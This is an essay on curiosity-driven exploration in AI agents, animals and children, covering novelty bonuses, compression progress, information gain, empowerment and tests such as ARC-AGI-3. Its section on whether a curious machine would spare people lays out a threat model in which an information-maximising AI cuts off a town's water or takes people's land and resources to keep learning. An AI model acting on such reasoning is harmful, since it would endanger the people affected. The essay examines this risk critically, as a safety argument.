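The comparison suggests that researchers had designed their bonuses around one unusual game, and that better learning programs accounted for some of the progress they had credited to curiosity. Bonuses can still help in other games, since Burda's agent scored 1,859 on Venture with one and nothing without it. That agent used a different learning program, and an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), tested its bonus without other techniques in the agent's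 design. But if a bonus helps only with certain learning programs and games, it is hard to argue that every successful learner needs one.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) found a similar tradeoff with different agents. Agents given bonuses often did better on games with rare rewards but much worse on the rest.

### Agents that adjust their own curiosity

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) let the agent learn how much curiosity each game requires. The result was the first learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Earlier leading agents had done so on 51 or 52.

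Agent57 gives a bonus for what is new in the current game. It multiplies this bonus by up to five for things that are also new over its whole training, as measured by random network distillation. It learns 32 policies with different values of β and of the discount factor γ. Policies that mainly pursue the score look much further ahead than the most exploratory ones. Before each game, a controller picks a policy, treating the choice as a bandit problem like the row of slot machines that Gittins analysed.

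The controller selects policies only by their game score. Agent57 can therefore seek novelty heavily in one game and hardly at all in another where it doesn't help. This fits Bostrom's picture of curiosity as a means to other goals better than it fits the strong claim. Curiosity also doesn't account for all of the agent's success, because Puigdomènech Badia's team made training more stable and improved how the agent connects a reward with actions taken long before it.

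*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) has the network predict samples from a normal distribution instead of fixed numbers, to make the bonus more consistent. The method assumes that the distributions for different screens are independent, although those for similar screens may well be similar.

### How far the likeness to animals goes

A count bonus works much like habituation. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe how animals turn towards new or surprising things and stop responding after a few exposures. But animals can forget something and find it new again, whereas a count never falls. Agent57 comes closer, since the memory it uses to judge what is new in the current game starts empty each time. More importantly, a positive bonus can only make novelty attractive. None of these programs behaves like the wild orangutans that avoided touching a strange object for months,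 although an engineer could probably get similar behaviour by making β negative.

Prediction error corresponds to surprise, and Modirshanechi and colleagues use sequences of letters to show how surprise differs from novelty. In AAABAAAB…, B is rarer than A, so it earns the larger count bonus. But an agent that has learned the pattern can predict every letter, so it gets no bonus for prediction error. If the letters came in random order, with A appearing three-quarters of the time, B would be both rarer and more surprising.

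The babies who banged a toy car after it seemed to pass through a wall were responding to this kind of surprise. But babies tend to look away from events that are very hard to predict, whereas the agent's reward keeps rising with its error. Something like the noisy screen can distract adults too. In research that Modirshanechi and colleagues review, people looking for rewards sought novelty even when random events distracted them from the search.

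Random network distillation is more like recognition, since the agent responds weakly to anything that looks familiar. The kakarikis are a good test of this comparison because they cared more about how a new ball moved than how it looked. A program that judges one picture at a time would respond more to how the ball looked, because the ball with the hidden bearing looks the same as the old one in any single picture.

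The program can also look as though it is playing. Once Burda's agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, or stepped on and off bridges that disappeared. Burda's team suggest it did this because dangerous situations are hard to get into and so remain rare in its experience. A young animal may also take risks in play, but a mistake can kill it. When the agent dies, the game restarts, and the team had arranged for bonuses earned after a death to keep counting, so the agent loses only the time it takes to get back through rooms it already knows.

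The formula that adds the bonus to the task reward may not describe how animals behave. Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that it conflicts with evidence that brains process information and reward along partly separate pathways, and with how quickly people can switch between seeking one and seeking the other. Morere and Ramos designed agents that are closer to animals in this respect, because the agents keep separate estimates of the bonus and the task reward and combine them only when they act.

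### Why an agent that avoids surprise might leave a dark room

Some theories of the brain start from the opposite idea, that living things try to keep surprise low. The best known is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of probability, as in the experiment with babies, but the probability comes from the creature's own model of the world. Critics object that real animals explore, whereas a creature trying to keep surprise low should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising.

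Friston replies that surprise depends on what the creature expects, and that evolution has given animals expectations that a dark room soon violates. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Each hour fed then adds 0.15 bits of surprise, and each hour hungry adds 3.3 bits. If unfamiliar sights outside add 2 bits an hour, a hungry animal that can find food quickly will accumulate less surprise by going outside than by staying in the room.

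This explains why the animal leaves the room to eat, but not why it would be curious. Once it is fed, the room adds no surprise and the world outside still adds 2 bits an hour, so it should go back in. Friston could answer that some animals also expect to move around and see new things, so sitting still would surprise them. That may be true, but then curiosity is one of the expectations put into the model, and an animal with different expectations could be content to stay in the room.

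Later versions of Friston's theory handle this better by assuming that a creature chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to reduce its uncertainty about the world. An animal that doesn't know what is in the dark room then has a reason to switch on the light, even though what it sees may surprise it. Infotaxis, the search rule that produces paths like those of flying moths, works in much the same way. But an animal that already knows the room and expects to learn nothing elsewhere no longer has this reason, so it could still leave the light off.

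## How to reward a machine for learning, compression and control

An agent that seeks surprise will watch coin flips for ever, and an agent that avoids surprise may never leave a dark room. Both problems disappear if the designer rewards the agent for the fall in its prediction error instead of the error itself:

learning progress = earlier error − later error.

The agent never makes progress at the screen of coin flips, so it earns nothing there. In the corridor, where the error halves with each visit, it earns 0.125 on its second visit, 0.0625 on its third and about 0.03 on its fourth. No matter how many visits it makes, these rewards can't add up to more than 0.25, the error it started with. The corridor therefore attracts the agent only while it has something left to learn there. The agent soon earns nothing in a dark room either, because it can predict everything inside.

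The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea since the early 1990s. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes how it developed. In 1990 he rewarded his curious programs for prediction errors, optimistically assuming that a predictor will improve wherever it is often wrong. In 1991 he rewarded improvement instead, using an extra neural network that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change in the long run. Noise pushed the predictor one way and then another without changing it much overall, so the extra network learned to predict no progress from noise.

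A 1995 version measured how far an observation changed the predictor's probabilities. In 1997 Schmidhuber had two programs bet against each other on the results of small experiments they designed. A program won only by predicting something its opponent got wrong, so it had to keep finding regularities that the other had missed. In 2010 he combined this work into a formal theory of creativity, fun and intrinsic motivation.

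### Compression progress

The general version of the theory treats learning as compression. An agent that can predict part of what it observes doesn't need to store that part, so a better model gives a shorter record of the past. Compression progress is the number of bits saved:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history),

where C is the number of bits needed to reproduce the history with that model, including the bits that describe the model.

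Suppose an agent has made 1,000 yes-or-no observations and found no pattern in them, so its record takes 1,000 bits. It then discovers a rule that takes 100 bits to state and leaves exceptions that take another 600. The record shrinks to 700 bits, and the agent receives a reward of 300, one for each bit saved. If the observations had been pure noise, no rule would have shortened the record and the agent would have received no reward. It would also receive none for a pattern it had already mastered, such as a light that alternates between on and off, because the record was already about as short as it could be.

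Both models have to reproduce the same history. Suppose the agent keeps observing until the old model would need 1,400 bits for the longer record and a new one needs 1,050. The new model saves 350 bits, but comparing its 1,050 bits with the 1,000 the agent started with would make it look worse.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. The decimals of pi look random to a program that only counts how often each digit appears, but a very short program can compute all of them. A learner that finds this program can store it in place of the digits and save nearly all the space. Schmidhuber uses the same idea to explain why people tire of a song they have just heard ten times and dislike one that seems to have no pattern. When he learned to juggle after the age of 25, he noticed that he grinned whenever he improved.

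Schmidhuber also claims that every intelligent system with future goals should be motivated to compress its history, because regularities in the past usually help it to plan. This is an argument for knowledge as a means to those goals. He accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing time would discover for itself whether curiosity was useful, but he recommends building curiosity in because real learners have limited time and rewards are often rare. He openly sets aside the possibility that it might be harmful. His case for curiosity is therefore much like the one from natural selection, and both depend on how dangerous exploring is.

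### Why progress is hard to measure

An agent can measure a prediction error immediately, but it has to estimate a change in its average error from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it wrongly gives a fair coin a 70% chance of landing heads. Its squared error is 0.09 after heads and 0.49 after tails. If it compares its average over ten flips with its average over the next ten, the difference will have a standard deviation of about 0.09, even though it has learned nothing. This is larger than the reward it gets on its third visit to the corridor. Averaging over 1,000 flips would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.009, but the agent would have to watch 2,000 flips to find out that it was learning nothing from the screen. An agent that was rewarded for every fall in error but not penalized for rises would do worse still, because it would keep collecting rewards from these fluctuations.

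Another problem with compression progress is that the reward can arrive long after the action that produced it, because testing two models on everything the agent has observed may take a long time. The rewards also shrink as the agent learns, and Schmidhuber points out that traditional reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour in these conditions.

A subject where progress is slow to start is hard to distinguish from noise. If an agent needs 500 attempts at a puzzle before its predictions improve, but moves on after 50 attempts without progress, it will never solve the puzzle. Waiting longer would help, but the agent would then also spend longer on every screen of random noise.

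### Choosing what to practise

The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan used learning progress to choose a robot's activities. The robot compares its recent errors at each activity with its earlier ones, and mostly practises whatever is improving fastest. It might have figures like these:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning its head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
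| Pushing a ball | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Pushing the ball with a stick | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Predicting coin flips | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

This robot would spend most of its time pushing the ball by hand. Once it could do that reliably, its progress would fall to zero. The stick would then be the most rewarding activity, and probably easier than before because the robot would know how the ball rolled. The robot would therefore work through the activities roughly in order of difficulty without a teacher. Infants pay attention to events they can learn from, which suggests that they may do something similar.

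Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, go further and let the robot set its own goals:

1. The robot picks a goal, such as moving the ball one metre to the right. It favours the kinds of goal on which it has recently improved.
2. It starts from the movement that it expects to come closest, and tries to improve on it for a limited time.
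3. It stores what it did and what happened.
4. It works out how well the same movement would have served its other goals.

For a simple robot with a ball, the score is exp(−‖g − d‖²), where g is the displacement the robot aimed for and d is the ball's actual displacement. If the ball goes one metre left instead of one metre right, g and d are two metres apart and the score is about 0.02. But the same push scores 1 for the goal of moving the ball one metre left, so the robot has learned something useful from a failure. It may also choose impossible goals, such as moving the ball 100 metres across a ten-metre room. Since it makes no progress on these, it soon chooses them less often.

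Forestier and colleagues tried the method on a real humanoid robot that could learn to use some objects as tools for moving others. They found that practising several kinds of problem could teach complex skills more efficiently than practising only those skills. The method needed so little computing power that it ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer for hobbyists. However, the robot could choose goals only from a range that engineers had supplied.

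### Information gain

An agent can also be paid for changing its beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, added this reward to the ordinary one:

total reward = task reward + η × D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs),

where η sets the strength of the agent's curiosity. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the new probability by log₂(new probability ÷ old probability), and then it adds up the results. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, this equals the expected fall in its uncertainty.

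Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the coin lands heads, the probability of two heads rises to two thirds and the agent gains about 0.08 bits of information about the coin. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair and the agent gains 1 bit. The expected gain from the first flip is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, every flip still carries 1 bit of surprise, but the agent learns nothing more about the coin.

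Exact beliefs about a complicated world take far too long to compute. Houthooft's team therefore used a neural network that stores a range of plausible values for each of its internal numbers, and rewarded the agent when an observation shifted those ranges. They tested it on three simulated tasks where reward was rare, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. Agents with a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while those with a bonus for information gain succeeded in most cases. The benefit was smaller where the ordinary reward already guided the agent, and a simple pole-balancing task didn't require better exploration. In another task, when η, the weight on the bonus, was too high, agents explored at the expense of the task reward.

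Houthooft and colleagues also connected this reward to Schmidhuber's compression progress. If the model fits its history as well as possible, compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments, so rewarding learning at all may matter more than which version is used.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

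Some theorists have removed the task reward altogether. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Its reward for each observation is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that observation. This works in a deterministic world, where anything the agent fails to predict must reveal something it didn't know. When chance is involved, the agent has the same weakness as other agents that seek surprise. Orseau said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that it might stare at a detuned television forever.

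Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. The new agent chooses actions to maximise

expected sum of D(beliefs after each observation ‖ beliefs before it).

An optimal Bayesian agent rewarded for information gain provably doesn't mistake noise for information, and provably learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. *AIXIjs* (2017) compares such an agent with agents that seek surprise, in a simulated grid with a source of random signals next to the starting square. The surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch the signals and stopped exploring, while the one that sought information gain ignored them.

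Orseau and colleagues also showed that their agent avoids traps it can't escape, but only because a trapped agent can't learn much. Suppose it could learn 1 bit by looking into a pit and another 20 bits elsewhere, but would learn nothing more if it fell in. Looking would be worthwhile only if the risk of falling were below 5%. If it had only 2 bits left to learn elsewhere, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. An agent rewarded only for learning may therefore take greater risks as it runs out of things to learn. It also can't allow for the danger of the pit unless it suspects that the pit is a trap.

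*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that these agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation. They fit the strong claim that a mind values information as an end, but only because their designers gave them no other reward to sacrifice. They show that a purely curious mind is possible in theory, and Bostrom's calculator of pi shows that an incurious one is possible too. Neither example shows which kind of mind evolution or training tends to produce.

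### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a reward for having options. Empowerment is how much influence an agent's actions have over what it will observe later:

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what it observes afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions.

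If every action has one certain result, an agent's empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results it can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or go back, which gives 1 bit. If walls surround it, it can only stay, so its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. Coin flips add nothing to its empowerment because it can't influence them.

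They suggest that natural selection may have favoured animals that behave as if maximising empowerment, since an animal with more options is better prepared for whatever happens. They don't consider the evidence conclusive. If they are right, an animal might investigate an unfamiliar path because it offers a way out, without any interest in the path itself.

Empowerment isn't a form of curiosity, however, and Salge and colleagues say they didn't design it to make agents explore. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but already has plenty of options may stay where it is. The measure has helped agents with tasks such as balancing a pole, so a machine can do some things well without an incentive to learn. But the agent needs a model of what its actions do, and somebody has to supply that model or give the agent another incentive to learn it.

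Engineers also have to decide which kinds of influence to reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends empowerment to groups and lets the designer specify which parts of the future each agent is rewarded for controlling. A robot rewarded for control over its own position would behave quite differently from one rewarded for control over its neighbours.

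### Curious robots that learned commands

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani gave simulated robots a curiosity reward based on information gain, and the robots learned faster with it. Each robot had two wheels and an arm, and had to learn what spoken commands meant. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands, such as "push forward red pillar". The researchers trained the robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120. Every robot also earned a reward for obeying, and a voice told it whenever it had carried out a command, even the wrong one.

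After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on. Robots without curiosity carried out 41% at that point and 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. These figures are averages over only ten robots in each group, though the gap at 60,000 rounds is very large.

The variety of commands mattered at least as much as curiosity, because a robot can't learn a general rule from too few examples, however much it explores. When the researchers cut the vocabulary to 48 possible commands and again trained the robots on a third of them, even the most curious robots carried out only 29% of the commands they hadn't been trained on.

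The reward also differs slightly from the one in *VIME*, because it measures how much an observation changes the robot's estimate of its current situation rather than its beliefs about how the world works. A screen showing random pictures might attract these robots too, because each picture would give them new information about what was in front of them.

Halfway through training, the robots often did things unrelated to their instructions. They knocked objects over although none of the tasks required it, according to *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a July 2026 announcement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Tinker compares this to children's play. But three of the six verbs were about pushing, so the robots may have toppled some of the objects through clumsy practice. Repeating the experiment without those verbs would show whether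 the robots still knocked things over.

### Would a curious machine spare people?

Some people hope that curiosity would make a very powerful machine safe. In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded xAI, recommended making AI as curious and truthful as possible, arguing that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Fortune (2023) reports that he thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. In an October 2026 interview translated by the Chinese site Huxiu, he still wanted to build in curiosity so that AI would value human civilisation. But he expected a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them.

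Schmidhuber similarly predicts, in a talk quoted by organism.earth, that artificial scientists will be "super interested" in the civilisation that produced them. To understand how intelligence arose on Earth, a machine would have to learn a great deal about people, and destroying them early would destroy much of the evidence.

Being interested in something does not imply caring about its welfare. A biologist may dissect frogs because they are fascinating. None of the rewards for learning includes a term for the welfare of whatever the machine is studying. If a machine that maximized only information could learn 100 bits by watching a town and 500 by cutting off the town's water, it would cut off the water unless doing so reduced its expected later learning by more than 400 bits.

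The reward also runs out. Suppose a machine learns 100 units from people in the first year and half as much in each year that follows. It can never learn more than 200 units from them. If it could learn 300 by using their land and electricity for something else, it would have no reason to leave them alone. People might keep producing surprises, and at 100 units a year they would provide 1,000 in ten years, more than the alternative. The argument therefore requires people to remain a better source of information than anything the machine could make with the same resources. Comparing humanity with Mars doesn't establish this, because a machine able to replace humanity could presumably build something more interesting than Mars.

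*Taking the AI's Perspective*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a machine that wanted to find simple explanations could make devices that turn a short seed into a long, random-looking sequence and then reveal the seed. If a 50-bit seed produced 10,000 bits, revealing it would shorten the record by nearly 10,000 bits, and the machine could repeat this far faster than people produce art or science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, raised this objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009.

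Schmidhuber's formula is a partial answer. It rewards improvements in the model, and a model that had learned how one device worked might not need to improve to deal with the next. To keep earning reward, the machine would then have to keep inventing new kinds of device. But it could do so without people, so it still doesn't follow that the machine would protect them.

The supplement presents Schmidhuber as arguing that AI would be protective of humans by default, but some of his remarks suggest otherwise. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted that AIs would be fascinated by life at first, lose interest once they understood it, and then find other AIs more interesting. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that people don't kill all the ants just because they are cleverer. This argument relies on indifference rather than curiosity, and it offers limited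 comfort, because builders destroy ants' nests without having anything against ants. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also expects AIs to have many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones.

A designer who wanted a machine to protect people would do better to include them directly in its reward. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot, rather than the robot's own. A machine rewarded for keeping that person's empowerment high would have a reason not to lock them up, whether or not it found them interesting. But empowerment depends on how many futures a person can bring about, not how good those futures are, so someone with eight equally miserable options still has 3 bits of it.

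## How to give people and machines the same test

Engineers can make a machine explore by rewarding it for novelty, learning or control, but that doesn't tell them whether it explores as well as a person does, or for the same reasons. Results from separate studies are hard to compare. The babies who banged a toy car did so within minutes of seeing it go through a wall, while a learning program may need millions of steps in a video game, and the two tasks have almost nothing in common. A fair comparison needs at least these conditions:

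- The players have the same surroundings and the same choice of actions. A program that receives a list of every object nearby has an advantage over a child who has to make sense of a picture.
- They have matching instructions and incentives. A child who is looking for a sweet may search quite differently from one who is just looking around.
- The measure doesn't depend on a particular body or on language. Researchers can time how long a baby looks at something, but many programs have no eyes to move. They can count the places visited or the rules learned for either.
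- The researchers know what each player knew beforehand. An adult who has played a lot of video games already expects keys to open doors.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because researchers can't remove what adults already know, such as what keys are for. They can only use a game new to everyone, or find out how much experience each player has and allow for it.

### Children in a maze

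In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) put young children in a three-dimensional maze on a screen. The children used a controller with the same four actions that a learning program would have in the maze. They first explored freely, then looked for a sweet in a maze with the same layout, and finally looked for it again with the most direct route blocked.

When exploring freely, some children covered about 22% of the maze, while others covered up to 71%. The first group later took 95 steps on average to find the sweet, and the second took 66. The keener explorers may have learned the layout before they had any use for it, as the middle claim predicts. But a child who was good with the controller would probably also cover more ground and find the sweet sooner. Kosoy and colleagues found no link between early exploration and speed once the direct route was blocked,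 even though knowing the rest of the maze should have helped most then. The experimenters had also told the children to explore, so the first phase doesn't show what they would have done unprompted.

The team compared the children's choices with depth-first search, a rule that follows each path to its end and then returns to the most recent junction with an untried path. At junctions, the children's choices matched this rule 90% of the time when they were exploring and 96% when they were looking for the sweet. Having a goal seems to have made them more systematic. Kosoy and colleagues expected most learning programs to search less systematically, but they reported no results from any, so they had not compared children with a curious machine.

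### An open-ended game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) tested people and learning programs in the same game, Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. The player has to find food and water, survive attacks, and gather materials for making tools. When the character dies, the player starts again in a new world. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 watched a video about the buttons, but the researchers gave them no goal and showed them no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes or stop sooner.

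The researchers trained one program with a reward for novelty and another with a reward for reaching varied situations. A third earned points for staying healthy and for completing achievements, such as making a pickaxe, on a list that the other players couldn't see. Each program trained for a million steps, which would take a person about 55 hours at the speed people played.

On every measure, adults explored better than both programs with intrinsic rewards. The program that earned points for achievements averaged about as many achievements per life as adults did, but its reward was designed for that. The programs needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores.

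Much of this gap may come from what people already knew. Most of the people had played Minecraft (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), while the programs had to discover that trees provide wood. Minecraft experience can't explain why adults did better than children, because more of the children had it, but it could easily explain why both learned so much faster than the programs. Researchers could check this by changing what everything in the game does, so that hitting water produces wood and trees are good to drink. If people still learned much faster, it would be harder to attribute their advantage to Minecraft experience.

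### What varied with progress

Lidayan and colleagues used records of play to calculate three quantities that don't require the player to have a body or a language. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were, and empowerment measured how much influence the player's actions had. The third was a stand-in for information gain, based on how often the player had tried each action in each situation.

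People with higher entropy and empowerment generally made more progress, but information gain showed no such link. Entropy rose quickly, then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The team suggests that variety may be the better guide early in exploration, when many new situations remain to be found, and that control may be the better guide later.

People may want information as well as variety and control, even though information gain showed no link to progress. The measure of information gain gives an action that a player has tried N times in a situation a value of log(1 + N), whatever the player learned from it. Suppose a player is facing a rock and none of five buttons does anything. With logarithms to base 2, pressing each button once gains 5 bits, or 1 bit per press, while pressing the same button five times gains about 2.6 bits, or 0.5 per press. A player who tried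 every button in front of every rock would therefore get a high score but make very little progress, which Lidayan and colleagues suggest as a reason for the missing link.

The other two measures have the opposite problem, because they partly measure progress. The researchers counted what the player was carrying as part of the situation, so a player who made a pickaxe entered a new one. Empowerment was a total over all situations, so it tended to grow as the player reached more of them.

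We also can't tell from these measures what a player wants. The program that earned points for achievements ended up with about as much entropy and empowerment as the one rewarded for novelty. Likewise, a person who wanted only to build better tools could get the same scores as a curious person.

The results also depend on how researchers describe a situation. Suppose a player spends equal time facing each of four trees. If the description includes each tree's position, these count as four situations and the entropy is 2 bits. If it records only that the player is facing a tree, they count as one situation and the entropy is zero. Lidayan and colleagues chose a description close to the second kind, and acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to this choice. The program rewarded for variety unexpectedly had lower entropy than the other two trained programs, perhaps because its reward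 used a different description of the game. An earlier abstract of the study, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that the information-based measures consistently rose with success, and made no exception for information gain.

Some players talked to themselves. Among the ten children who said enough to analyse, how often they mentioned goals correlated strongly with their progress (0.8), but how often they asked questions did not. A language model sorted the remarks, and it counted "um maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die" as a goal. That remark is probably the most direct evidence of curiosity in the study, but a rat or a program without language couldn't produce anything like it.

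Crafter comes closer than the maze to testing whether people explore unasked, because the players had no task and could leave. But they were still given a game, and anyone who knows Minecraft would know roughly what to do in it. Far more children than adults stopped early, including some who were progressing very quickly. When players leave might be a useful measure of curiosity, particularly if they have something else they enjoy doing.

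### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a harder test for machines. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or select a square, and has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for go. They relied on ideas they expected every player to have, such as that objects persist and can collide. They kept most of the games private so developers couldn't train models on them.

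The score for each level depends on how many moves the player needs:

score = (human baseline ÷ player's moves)²,

with a small allowance for beating the baseline. A player who takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't count. The foundation tested 486 members of the public while developing the games, and kept only those that at least two people could finish at the first attempt.

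When the games came out, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In this second set-up, at its highest effort setting, it used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

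That median includes only people who finished the level. On a level that half the testers finished, the median finisher did better than about three-quarters of everyone who tried it, so the model was beating a fairly high standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one game finished it, but only six of the twelve who tried another did.

Newer models have done better still. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results that the foundation released on 4 December:

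| Model | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The second set-up seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the test understated what the company's models could do. With similar changes, an earlier model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software designed for these games.

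This limit is sensible because purpose-built software can contain its designer's knowledge of the games. With software that researchers had developed on a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another.

Counting moves also leaves out expense and the thinking done before each move. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus a small bonus for finishing. A model can think at length before each move, so it may learn more from a single move than a person playing quickly. That would make it better at learning from few observations, but not necessarily more inclined to seek them.

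### Why a good explorer need not be curious

These results are strong evidence that a machine can seek information efficiently in a world it hasn't seen before. They are much weaker evidence of curiosity, because both the models and the human testers had a use for what they learned about the rules. The foundation told the models, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It paid the testers at least $115 a session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The motive in the weak claim is therefore enough to explain what they did.

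The foundation also excluded some testers who rushed through the games with little effort, often giving up on the harder ones. This makes sense in a test of ability, but a study of curiosity should include people who aren't interested in working out a strange game.

The scoring also works against idle curiosity. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio heavily penalises exploratory moves and favours planning. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 moves, and a player who could win in 20 uses another 10 to find out what an odd-looking object does. The player's score falls from 100% to 44%. OpenAI says that models don't know how ARC Prize will score them, so the penalty can't discourage them from investigating. But a curious model would still rank below an equally able one that went straight for the win.

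Early curiosity might help later in the same game, because later levels combine rules from earlier ones and count for more. With five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. If those 10 extra moves came on the first level, they would lower the total by about 4 percentage points. If they also cut the last level from 30 moves to 20, that would add about 19 points. A player that investigates things before it has a use for them could therefore beat one that doesn't, though the published scores don't show whether any player won this way.

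An agent can do well without an intrinsic reward. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without a learned policy for exploring. It uses an open-source language model to propose rules for a game, tests them with short bursts of moves, and keeps a file of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It behaves much like a careful experimenter, but all of this behaviour can serve the goal of winning.

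The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. They contain no random noise to distract a player that can't resist it.

### A test that an animal could take

A better test of curiosity would give the player a task and then offer it something to learn that has nothing to do with the task. Mazes are a good starting point, since Kosoy and colleagues borrowed their blocked route from experiments on rats by the psychologist Edward Tolman. Researchers could build a real maze for rats and a simulated one with the same layout for people and programs:

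1. The player learns to go along a corridor to collect a reward: food for a rat, coins for a child, or points for a program. There are doors along the way, so that it learns how to open them.
2. Three side rooms then become available, none of which ever contains a reward. Each has a lever that switches on a light. In the first room the light alternates between left and right, in the second it comes on at a random side, and in the third it always comes on at the left.
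3. At first, visiting a room doesn't reduce the player's reward. Later, each visit forfeits part of it, and the researchers vary how much.
4. Finally, the researchers block the corridor. The only way to the reward is now through the first room, which has two exits. Only the exit on the side where the light will come on next is unlocked.

A curious player should visit the first room until it can predict the light, and then lose interest. A player that seeks surprise should keep going back to the second room. A player that just likes pressing levers has no reason to prefer either room to the third, and one looking for food should lose interest in all three at about the same rate. The free visits test the middle claim, and the visits that forfeit reward test the strong claim.

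Researchers could set the amount a player gives up for information as a share of its usual reward. If a trip normally brings 10 pellets or 10 points, the player might give up 2 of them for a visit. A rat and a program that both accept this loss don't necessarily value knowledge equally, because points may matter much less to the program than food does to a hungry rat. But the researchers would at least know that each gave up something it would otherwise have worked for.

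The players' histories matter as much as the maze. A wild rat may have learned that new places often contain food, so it would be better to use laboratory rats whose histories are known, and to give them several days to get over any fear of the rooms. The researchers should tell a child about the coins but not about their interest in the rooms. They would have to report everything a program had been rewarded for in training. A language model also needs a prompt, which should mention collecting points but not exploring.

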